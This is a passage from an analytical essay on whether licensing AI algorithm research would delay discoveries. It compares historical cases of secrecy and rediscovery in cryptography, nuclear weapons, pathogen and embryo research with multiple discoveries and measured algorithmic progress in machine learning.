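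Scientists also kept studying the brain chemistry that had made LSD interesting. *Global research in schizophrenia and serotonin* puts the growth in papers on that subject at 12.2% for 1955 to 1969 and 20.8% for 1970 to 1990, after prohibition. Losing LSD as a tool may still have kept them from learning some things, since Nutt says that when his group finally gave people psilocybin and LSD, the results transformed scientists' understanding of one type of serotonin receptor.

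### Human embryos in Britain

Britain has licensed research on human embryos since the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. On paper this is the most demanding of the licences described here, because scientists must justify the research itself as well as their handling of the material. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* sets out the conditions. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) must be satisfied that a project is necessary or desirable for one of the purposes in the Act, and that scientists couldn't use animals or existing stem cells instead. Donors must agree to the use of their embryos in research, and growing an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days is a crime.

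Yet this licence may have helped the field survive. Parliament passed the Act after nearly a decade of political turmoil over the moral status of embryos. *The embryo as moral work object* describes the creation of the HFEA as crucial to that vote because it made the research publicly accountable. Legislators who would not have trusted scientists to regulate themselves could vote for supervised research. If the realistic alternative was a ban, the licence increased the amount of research.

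British scientists still do ambitious work under HFEA research licences. *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* reports experiments in which scientists in Cambridge and London edited genes in human embryos. *Suppression of ERK signalling promotes pluripotent epiblast in the human blastocyst* is about how cells in the early embryo keep the ability to form every tissue. The HFEA's committees and a separate ethics committee reviewed both projects, and both had inspections. The projects shared two research licences, so a laboratory can spread the effort of obtaining one over several studies.

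Two successful projects can't show how much research Britain would have had without the Act. International comparisons don't help much either. Spain, for example, bans creating embryos for research, as *Stem Cells and Infertility* notes, but it also differs from Britain in many other ways that affect science. The argument that licensing sustained the field therefore depends mostly on the politics of 1990 and on a guess about what Parliament would otherwise have done.

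A licence can either deter research or legitimise it, depending on what would happen without one. Where research would otherwise be unrestricted, as with anthrax before 1997, a licence adds cost and delay. Where the public would otherwise demand a ban, a licence can give scientists legal security and reassure their funders. The British law on embryo research does both, since it protects experiments during the first 14 days and forbids them afterwards.

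Research on AI algorithms is now lawful and well funded, so a licence would at first deter it. That could change if public fear of AI led legislators to seriously consider a ban. Companies might then welcome a licence, as British embryologists had reason to, and it might attract money and recruits that would otherwise have stayed away. Anyone who wanted to delay the research would have to judge such a licence by what it forbade, because the work it allowed could speed up.

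### Whether discoveries came later or somewhere else

None of this evidence directly measures when a discovery would first have been made anywhere in the world. The select-agent rules are American. Germany has required scientists who work with dangerous pathogens to hold a state licence since 1900, but Morse reports that it passed no new security law in response to the events of 2001. German laboratories could continue much as before while American ones tightened security. Some American scientists may also have moved abroad. Because American output grew, there is no sign that discoveries about anthrax or Ebola came later than they would have with neither the rules nor the extra money. At most, the rules reduced the amount of research that the extra money paid for.

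LSD research is more likely to have been delayed worldwide. Sandoz stopped supplying the drug everywhere in 1966, and a United Nations convention of 1971 led most countries to restrict it, so researchers had few places to study it. A 2012 analysis pooled six early trials of LSD for alcoholism and, according to Nutt, found an effect as large as that of any current treatment. If that is right, a promising result went almost unused for over forty years, despite a large medical need and thousands of psychiatrists who might have followed it up.

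This is a striking counterexample to the idea that somebody will always pursue a ripe discovery, but it is a poor guide to AI. Sandoz's patent on LSD had expired by the time the company withdrew, and drug companies had little interest in paying for trials. Licensing may have been enough to stop research that nobody expected to profit from, but it could be much less effective against work on an algorithm that would cut a company's computing bill by a third.

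### What an inspector can find

Officials can enforce all these licences because the research needs something physical. American regulators approve shipments of select agents and inspect the rooms where scientists keep them. Between 2004 and 2010 they recorded 3,412 transfers, with one confirmed loss in transit and no thefts. Sandoz could end most LSD research by refusing to deliver the drug. British embryologists depend on fertility clinics and consenting donors, and the HFEA can visit their laboratories.

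Even physical control has gaps. Casadevall and Relman note that many select agents live in the wild, where a person with some training could collect them. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* identifies a newer problem, the ability of laboratories to make genetic material to order. For viruses, the American rules cover synthetic copies of a listed agent's whole genome but not shorter dangerous sequences. Controlling physical samples achieves less as it becomes easier to turn written information into a pathogen.

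An algorithm is written information, so a researcher needs only a computer to work on one, with no sample, donor or patient. The more computing power the work needs, the fewer people could do it unnoticed. An inspector who found the computer would also have to work out what its programs were for, which is harder than finding an unregistered vial of anthrax.

The delays that pathogen researchers describe therefore wouldn't necessarily occur in AI research. Connell waited almost three years because she could not begin without the bacteria, and anyone who ignored the law would also have had to obtain them. A licence for algorithmic research could cause similar delays for applicants by requiring security clearance or guarded premises, but someone who never applied could start work the same day.

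## How long secret discoveries stayed undiscovered by others

When the first finder keeps a discovery secret, others go on searching, and a historian who later learns both dates can measure the full gap between discovery and rediscovery. A licence might cause a similar gap, since outsiders would have to find for themselves any results that licensed laboratories kept secret.

A secret discovery is a clean test of how long rediscovery takes only if outsiders wanted the result, had no leaks to help them and didn't know that anyone had succeeded. Two discoveries in cryptography, the science of codes, nearly meet these conditions. They are also the closest historical parallel to AI algorithms, because both discoveries were mathematics that people could work out with little equipment. Nuclear physics provides more cases, but physicists needed scarce materials and governments had spies.

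### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that by the 1960s armed forces needed so many keys that they had become hard to manage. He recalls that everyone, including him, thought secure communication without a shared secret was obviously impossible, so nobody had reason to look for a way.

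Then Ellis came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report describing a call in which the listener adds noise to the line and subtracts it at his own end. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, although the callers share no secret. Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way. One night in bed, he proved in a few minutes that they could in principle, using lookup tables far too large to build. He reported the proof inside GCHQ in January 1970.

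Finding a practical method took almost four more years. Clifford Cocks recalls in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (2008) that GCHQ's mathematicians and engineers made several studies between 1970 and 1973 without any useful result. In November 1973 he found a method based on the product of two large primes. Anyone can use the product to lock a message, but only someone who knows the primes can unlock it. His colleague Malcolm Williamson described a different method in January 1974 and thought of a simpler one that autumn.

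Williamson's simpler method works even with small numbers. Alice and Bob openly agree to use powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 11. Alice secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. Bob secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder of 2⁷ = 128, which is 7. Alice raises Bob's number to the power 3, Bob raises Alice's to the power 7, and both get a remainder of 2, their shared key. An eavesdropper would have to work out the secret powers, which is easy here but impractical when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Ellis calls the idea "obvious once some-one else has thought of it".

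Outside GCHQ, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in a paper that Cocks dates to January 1976. They had no working method and no proof that one could exist, and Ellis remarked that they were at the point where he had started in 1969. In November 1976 they published a method that was the same as Williamson's second. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the method now called RSA, which includes Cocks's method as a special case. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997.

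The gaps were about six years for the idea, three years and five months for RSA, and two years for Williamson's second method. A lack of materials can't explain them, and there is no sign of espionage. Few researchers outside the agencies worked on cryptography, since professional cryptographers mostly worked in closed communities. Many people who might have looked for a method presumably also believed, as Ellis did at first, that none could exist.

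Once the idea was in print, researchers moved much faster. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to a working method, while Diffie and Hellman published a working method ten months after their first paper. That fits the reply that sharing speeds up research, but it is only one comparison, and Diffie and Hellman had a head start because they were already working on the problem when they published their first paper.

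The British also made little use of their discovery. Cocks says that 1970s technology was inadequate for it, and he dates the first commercial products to about 1985. Earlier publication might therefore have brought public-key cryptography into use much less than three years sooner. Another reason, which Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* points out, is that the British did not think of digital signatures, one of the main uses of the idea. Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) recounts that when Diffie later asked Ellis about the discovery, Ellis replied that "you people made much more of it than we did".

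### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and its central computer. IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and each round mixes in part of a secret key.

An attacker can't follow one message through the cipher's rounds for long, because unknown key bits affect every step. IBM's designers found a way around this problem, later named differential cryptanalysis. The attacker takes two messages that differ in a chosen way and follows the difference between them. The cipher applies the same key bits to both messages, so the key cancels out of the comparison. Some differences lead to particular later differences more often than chance would predict, and with enough pairs the attacker can work out the key.

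*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) reports that the IBM team knew this method by 1974 and designed DES to resist it. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, IBM kept its design rules secret because they would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers.

The first public signs came in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to attack a cipher called FEAL. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began their own work that year, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) followed in July. Counting from 1974, the gap was 14 years to den Boer's partial discovery and 16 years to full publication.

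Coppersmith helped to design DES, so he had an interest in defending it, but Biham and Shamir's results support his account that the designers knew about the attack. Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and their attack was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds. DES has 16 rounds, and it would be a remarkable coincidence for that to be just enough to resist the attack if the designers had not known about it.

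Many people tried to break DES after 1977, so lack of interest doesn't explain this gap well. Capable researchers missed the method for at least eleven years while working on a cipher whose designers had known it. Part of the reason may be that IBM had designed DES to resist the method, which hid the weakness from anyone who practised on that cipher. Den Boer and Murphy both made their discoveries on a different cipher, FEAL. The number of academic cryptographers had also grown by the late 1980s.

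The IBM team found the method in 1974, but nobody doing public research found it for the next fourteen years. Several researchers then reached it between 1988 and 1990, and the short gaps between their discoveries are evidence that it had become easy to find by then. A historian who knew only the public papers might infer that removing one of these researchers would have delayed the method by a year or two, but could not tell from the papers that people had been able to find it since 1974.

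### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Nuclear physicists debated a version of the futility argument before the Second World War. In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, learned that uranium atoms could split. If each split released particles that split further atoms, the chain reaction might make a bomb possible. He asked physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject, and Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes what happened.

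Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" But by mid-March, both the Columbia physicists and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had found that splitting uranium does release such particles. Fermi reluctantly agreed to follow the majority, and Columbia asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold back its papers. Leading physicists in Britain, a group in Washington and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed to help, though Bohr doubted that the work would stay secret.

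Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle, and his group feared losing funding if others published first. The group also doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, or that manuscripts passed between laboratories would stay out of German and Soviet hands. Meanwhile, some at Columbia were calling the attempt futile. Columbia gave up, and on 22 April the French published their estimate of how many particles each split released. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, which began supporting research.

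Weart found that only Joliot's group and Fermi's were doing this kind of experiment, although both believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question. They made the discovery almost simultaneously, but if both had stopped, nobody else was about to make it. Other ideas did occur to many people. Between June 1939 and February 1940, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union separately concluded that a reactor could work if they found a suitable material to slow the particles down, but none of them published this.

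Secrecy over that material had a very different result. In early 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon was suitable. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who had given up on secrecy a year earlier, then made the same request. German scientists measured carbon themselves later that year and wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable. They turned to a much rarer material and never obtained enough of it. For them, the gap lasted at least the remaining five years of the war. Most of that gap came from an experimental mistake, which no licensing authority could count on, although researchers who can't check their results against other people's are more likely to persist in such mistakes.

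In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled publication in the field, though it had no legal powers. Authors could expect their papers to be published eventually with the original date, so they lost less credit by waiting. The arrangement was close to a licence condition on publication, and it worked because American physics had few important journals and most physicists feared Germany.

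But the lack of publications also suggested that secret work was under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked for new foreign papers on fission and found none. According to the Linda Hall Library, he concluded that other countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Scientific Russia, a Russian science site, adds that Soviet intelligence confirmed the foreign work. Flyorov had helped discover a new form of fission in 1940. JF Ptak Science Books quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that the lack of American response to that discovery helped convince the Soviets that there was an American bomb project.

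Breit's committee had let harmless papers through, and Flyorov still noticed the gap in publications. An authority that blocked papers on one promising AI method could likewise draw attention to it. Restricting a broad area would make the important method harder to identify.

### Knowing that a thing is possible

After August 1945, physicists knew that an atomic bomb would work. Knowing that a goal is achievable saves time because researchers no longer have to wonder whether it is, and governments are more willing to fund the work.

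*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Physics Today, 2012) recounts how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the autumn of 1945 to learn how the atomic bomb worked and publish the details. They extrapolated from an official American report and had a manuscript by early 1946. Former bomb scientists were arguing at the time that there was "no secret to be kept". The Pennsylvania group's work gives that claim some support with regard to a general understanding of the bomb, though writing a manuscript falls far short of building a weapon.

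The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. It had a great deal of help from knowing that a bomb was possible, from the official American report on the project, and from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the project. Most of the four years went to producing materials and building factories, so the gap doesn't show how long the Soviet Union would have needed to find the idea.

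Five states then went on to thermonuclear weapons, which release far more energy:

| State | First atomic test | First full thermonuclear test | Years after the first American thermonuclear test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.0 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 14.6 |
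| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 15.8 |

These dates depend on what counts as a full thermonuclear weapon. Counting a more limited Soviet design, tested in August 1953, would reduce the first gap to nine months. All five dates are for successful tests, which came after the underlying idea and much engineering.

France had the atomic bomb more than four years before China, but it took eight and a half years to get from an atomic to a thermonuclear test, while China took two years and eight months. Both knew that thermonuclear weapons were possible, so secrecy about whether they could work can't explain the difference. Priorities, people and organisation probably can, so even a group that knows exactly what it wants may take years longer than another.

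### Countries that built centrifuges alone

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. In 1960 the United States tried to make centrifuge research secret again, but people working elsewhere had made the main advances. Americans then needed a security clearance for work that Europeans could do more freely (*Zippe's Centrifuges*, Restricted Data, 2012). A purely American licence would create much the same situation if the leading researchers were abroad.

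Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states can now build the basic machine without foreign help. Jenkins, a former British ambassador, summarizes the study in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* and says that thirteen of twenty states built enrichment plants without outside help, but Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

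This is strong evidence that controlling a technology does not prevent determined states from obtaining it. It is weaker evidence about rediscovery, because the necessary information had long been public and the states knew that centrifuges worked. The counts also don't include a typical delay in years. Jenkins notes Kemp's view that controls do delay states, since they must develop the machines themselves and solve the problems that arise. Much earlier, a contractor had given the American government similar advice in a report described in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. The contractor predicted that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a secret plant but would need foreign help to do it quickly.

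Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology was a barrier at first, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering caught up. Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their institutions couldn't run a research programme. So the thirteen successes do not mean that any group with the right information would succeed, and the count also leaves out states that never tried.

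### The gaps compared

| Discovery or achievement | First group | Next group | Gap | Main influences on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography as an idea | GCHQ, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, January 1976 | 6 years | Small pool; belief that it was impossible |
| RSA | GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3.4 years | Small pool; publication of the idea in 1976 shortened it |
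| Williamson's second method | GCHQ, autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years | Small pool |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Den Boer, Biham, Shamir and Murphy, 1988–90 | 14–16 years | Small pool at first; DES hid the weakness |
| A reactor could work with the right material | One of four countries, from June 1939 | The other three, by February 1940 | Under 9 months | Strong interest; published groundwork |
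| Carbon is suitable for a reactor | United States, early 1940 | Germany, not during the war | Over 5 years | Mistaken measurement |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years | Materials lengthened it; spies and known possibility shortened it |
| Thermonuclear weapon | United States, 1952 | Four other states, 1955–68 | 3–16 years | Materials, priorities and people; known possibility shortened it |

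Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed to each of these gaps. The cryptographic gaps are the most useful for judging research licensing, because scarce materials and spies had little effect on them.

### The secrets that are missing

Ellis explains that cryptographers normally may reveal a secret only once it is clear that keeping it would bring no further benefit. By then, outsiders usually know it already. GCHQ disclosed its work twenty years after RSA appeared, and Coppersmith published IBM's work four years after Biham and Shamir's paper. If nobody had rediscovered these methods, they might still be secret and therefore missing from the table.

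This makes the known gaps shorter on average than the gaps for all secrets. If outsiders have a 5% chance of finding any given secret each year, the average gap is twenty years. But if agencies disclose only the secrets that outsiders have found, then after 25 years a historian would know of about seven secrets in ten, and the average gap for those seven would be only ten years.

Some short gaps are missing too. If an agency found a method a month before a university did, it would have little reason to announce it, and historians would have little reason to write about it. After the GCHQ announcement, Schneier pointed out that outsiders didn't know whether the NSA had found public-key cryptography before hearing of it from the British. If it had, two agencies may have made the discovery close together, long before the public did. The missing cases therefore bias estimates of the gap both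 upward and downward, though the secrets that nobody has rediscovered matter most for estimating the longest delays.

### What the range supports

In the four cryptographic cases, the secret discoveries stayed undiscovered by others for two to sixteen years, far longer than the few months that the argument that licensing is futile requires. These cases are good evidence that rapid rediscovery is not a general rule, because they show that a capable research community can miss valuable mathematics for years even when finding it takes no special equipment.

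The public-key case is weak evidence about how long any particular AI method would stay undiscovered. If the chance of rediscovery is the same each year, a single gap of 3.4 years is compatible with a true average of about one to 66 years (a 90% interval). Counting all three public-key gaps adds little, because they came from the same few people and the same change of outlook.

AI companies also employ far more people to look for better training methods than universities employed in cryptography in the 1970s. In the simple waiting-time model, a pool of researchers ten times as large would have cut the 3.4-year gap to four months and a 14-year gap to 17 months. A licence that then removed nine-tenths of that pool would restore the original gaps. So the cryptographic cases are a better guide to a field that a licence has already shrunk than to AI research as it is now.

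What rivals know also depends on the kind of licence. If licensed companies could keep a method secret but sell the resulting system, everyone would learn that such a system was possible, as OpenAI's rivals did from its reasoning model o1. Rivals would then have a known goal and a reason to spend money on it, like the states that built thermonuclear weapons after 1952. If the licence kept everyone from doing the research, there would be no such demonstration, and outsiders would be more like the cryptographers who saw no point in looking for a method they believed impossible.

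## How often machine-learning ideas were found twice, and how fast they spread

Machine-learning researchers have made several important discoveries more than once, sometimes within weeks. These cases support the futility argument only if the later groups would have succeeded without the earlier ones. That seems to be true of some later groups, but others started after learning that somebody had already succeeded.

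### Backpropagation

A neural network produces its output by combining its input with a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Backpropagation works backwards from the error in that output to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. A programmer can then adjust all the parameters at once to reduce the error, using a few times the computation needed to run the network.

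Engineers and mathematicians repeatedly derived backpropagation, often for purposes other than training neural networks. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson used versions of it around 1960 to plan flight paths. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki as a way to trace rounding errors. Paul Werbos used it for forecasting in the social sciences in his 1974 Harvard thesis, and described its use in neural networks in 1981. David Parker at Stanford and David Rumelhart in San Diego both worked it out in about 1982, and Yann LeCun published a version in Paris in 1985. It became widely known only after Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described it in *Nature* in 1986.

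The later discoverers of backpropagation seem to have worked independently, though they all started from the same elementary calculus. As with differential cryptanalysis, several discoveries came close together after a long gap. Neural networks were out of fashion in the 1970s, so hardly anyone was looking for a way to train them. If an American licensing requirement had stopped both Parker and Rumelhart in 1982, LeCun would presumably still have published in 1985. Even that delay might have made little difference to today's AI, because the faster chips and additional data needed for very large networks weren't available until about 2012.

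### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder learns to compress each example, such as a photograph of a face, into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the example from that list. It also learns how those numbers vary, so it can make new faces from numbers drawn at random.

The random draw is what made such a system hard to train, because backpropagation can't work backwards through a throw of the dice. The solution was to draw the randomness separately and then stretch and shift it:

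z = μ + σ × ε.

Here ε is a random number from a fixed distribution, and the network learns μ and σ. If μ is 2, σ is 0.5 and ε is 1, then z is 2.5. Raising μ to 2.1 raises z to 2.6, so backpropagation can calculate the effect of changing μ even though ε is random.

Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, posted a paper with this solution on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at DeepMind in London, posted theirs 27 days later. Kingma and Welling acknowledged that the other group had worked independently, and 27 days would have been very little time to read the first paper and produce the second.

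This is the strongest example supporting the futility argument in the history of machine learning. Stopping the Amsterdam group would have delayed the idea by less than a month, and stopping DeepMind's group would not have delayed it at all. An American licensing requirement would have stopped neither group. But both drew on the same published research on autoencoders and approximating probabilities, and one or both might have taken much longer if they had lost access to it some years earlier. The 27-day gap between the two groups also doesn't show how far behind a third group was.

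### Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Developers train one by reinforcement learning, giving it problems whose answers a program can check and rewarding the attempts that reach the right answer. Through this training, the model learns habits such as checking its steps or starting again.

OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, but disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model improved with more training and more computing time per answer. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, two Chinese companies released reasoning models: DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, and Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5. Both companies published how they had trained their models.

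The two Chinese models were released zero days apart, but both companies already knew about o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that collects data on AI, likens such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, others realise that they can too and try much harder. The essay also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had released little information.

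By September 2024, DeepSeek already had its own method of reinforcement learning, which it had published that February in a paper on solving mathematical problems. It might therefore have reached something like R1 without OpenAI's example, but nobody can say how much later.

The 130 days are counted from OpenAI's release, and OpenAI must have discovered the method some time before that. Press reports from November 2023 described an OpenAI project called Q*, which could supposedly solve simple mathematical problems. If Q* was an early form of the same method, OpenAI had it working about 14 months before the Chinese companies published, and announced nothing for the first nine or ten of those months.

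So the variational autoencoder is a true multiple discovery, while the reasoning models are closer to the thermonuclear weapons that states built after 1952.

### Ideas that nobody used or found

Counting only these cases would make AI research look faster than it is, because other ideas took years to spread. One of them, the diffusion model, is used in most of today's image generators. Developers add noise to pictures a little at a time until only noise remains, and the model learns to undo each step. It can then start with pure noise and remove it until a new picture appears.

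Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the idea of diffusion models in March 2015. The first pictures were unimpressive, and most people working on image generation preferred a rival method from 2014. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, at Stanford, developed a closely related method in a different way. In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel, at Berkeley, produced diffusion pictures that could compete with the best from other methods.

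That was five years and three months after the publication of a paper that anyone could read for free, on a problem that many well-funded groups were trying to solve. Part of the delay had other causes, since the Berkeley group had better network designs and faster chips than anyone had in 2015. But the case shows that an idea can spread freely and still go unused until someone sees what it is good for. Both of the groups that revived it worked in California, so a single licensing requirement could have stopped both.

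A second example, more directly about money, is how a company should split a fixed compute budget between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In March 2022, a DeepMind group led by Jordan Hoffmann found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way.

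The earlier advice was wrong for mundane reasons. According to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the tests used small models, left some of the parameters out of the count, and kept fixed a setting at the start of training that should have varied. Every company that trained large models had a reason to check the advice, yet 26 months passed before anyone published a correction. Outsiders don't know which recipe many models of that period followed, so some company may have known about the error and kept quiet.

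### Whether somebody would already have found a better paradigm

These ideas were missing pieces of an established kind of AI. Byrnes expects a much larger advance, the brain-like learning algorithm that he thinks could be trained on one graphics card. The obvious objection is that companies have put billions of dollars into AI, so somebody would already have found a far more powerful kind of algorithm if one existed.

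Byrnes replies in *Foom & Doom 1* that effort does not guarantee discovery. His example is the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a long-standing million-dollar prize. He is not sure that billions would have produced a proof either, and he thinks the proof could turn out to be short and elegant. He also recalls that researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework.

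His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a single learning algorithm that can do science and run companies. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how it does this, and they still disagree about the basics. He therefore thinks at least one important algorithm has yet to be discovered.

The cortex is good evidence that a powerful learning algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple or very different from the networks people already train. A critic could also reply that an incomplete version would appear first and attract money, so many groups would be close behind when anyone finished it. Byrnes doubts there would be time for this. He guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research separate a version that looks irrelevant from one far more capable than people, which a team of ten could do in three years at most.

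If Byrnes is right that the missing algorithm is hard to find even for a large pool of researchers, parallel discovery is a poor reason to call a licence futile. He guesses that human-level AI is 5 to 25 years away. Suppose the expected wait for the algorithm is 15 years and each group's chance of finding it is constant. Removing half of the groups would then add another 15 years. Byrnes thinks a licence could in principle cause a very long delay, but he expects almost none in practice because he doubts that any government will regulate the relevant researchers.

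### A few ideas account for most of the measured gain

How much the rates of rediscovery and spread matter depends on whether progress comes from a few large ideas or thousands of small ones. Licensing that delayed a major idea could set the whole field back, but delaying one minor improvement would hardly affect overall progress.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the ideas behind the gains in language models between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones, one at a time. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score at predicting text. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

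They then compared the modern design with the one it replaced, the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. At small scale, all the changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the savings from the separate changes gives a factor of 21.7, so some of the savings evidently overlapped.

These savings are tiny beside the usual estimate for the whole period. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had put the total at a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by scale. When they trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy standard and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended this trend to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

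| Source of the gain | Factor saved at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Balancing model size and text correctly | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

Each idea's share is measured on a logarithmic scale because savings multiply. By this measure, two ideas account for 88% of the gain, and the second is the correction that nobody published for 26 months.

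An LSTM trained on the 2023 compute budget would have matched a transformer trained on 1/352 of it. Compute budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so by a rough calculation, a company without the transformer would have been a little over four years behind. A company without an improvement that cut compute needs by a factor of 1.5 would have been about three and a half months behind. Delaying the few largest ideas therefore matters far more than delaying smaller ones, unless a great many smaller ones are delayed.

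It is unclear whether a licence could have delayed the transformer for long. Eight researchers at Google published it in June 2017, and after that nobody needed to find it again. It therefore looks like an idea found only once, so there is no rediscovery gap to measure for the idea that contributed most. Researchers have since built alternatives, such as Mamba and xLSTM, that perform about as well at the sizes tested, so a substitute might have appeared even if Google had not published. But these alternatives came more than six years later, from people who had studied the transformer and were trying to beat it.

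A licensing authority would also have had trouble recognising the idea's importance. The 2017 paper was about translating English into German and French. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an improvement whose benefits grow with scale can look modest in small tests, so even its inventors may underestimate it.

#### How firm the finding is

The estimate of 352 comes from a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while leading models of 2023 had many billions. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference in how the two designs improve with scale by 25% in either direction, the two big ideas still accounted for most of the gain. They may not have found the best settings for the LSTM, though, because few people have tried to make one work at scale. Better settings would reduce the transformer's advantage.

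They also didn't test improvements in training data. One group of researchers claims that its carefully selected dataset made training ten times as efficient, although most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another. The study also doesn't cover progress since 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in the compute for initial training. If that is right, reasoning models are a third large idea, in addition to the other two.

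In contrast to the experiments, Ho and colleagues found that allowing newer algorithms to save more compute at larger scale hardly improved their fit to the published results of past models. The experiments are more convincing on this point because they compare the two designs directly. In the historical data, newer models also used more compute, so the effects of algorithms and compute are hard to separate.

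Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but explain it differently. Companies were increasing compute very quickly, so researchers had a strong incentive to look for algorithms that worked well at large scale. Under a compute cap, they might look for algorithms that work well with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress substantially, but the slowdown would be smaller if researchers can change direction in this way.

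### Why estimates of the yearly rate differ so much

Peter Barnett's range for how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, from 3 to 60 times a year, is wide partly because researchers have measured different things:

| What they measured | Period | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a 2012 system at recognising images | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Language models, adding up known innovations | 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
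| Language models, fitting a trend to published results | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Catching up with capabilities that an earlier model had reached | Recent models | Perhaps 60 times |

The first figure is the yearly equivalent of a 44-fold improvement that Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured. The second comes from Gundlach and colleagues, and the third from Ho and colleagues. The highest comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's December 2025 blog post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

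The two estimates for language models cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A company trying to match last year's best model can also use reasoning, better data and later stages of training, and may learn from the older model's answers. It also knows that its target is achievable. A measure of catching up includes all these advantages, so it should show a higher rate.

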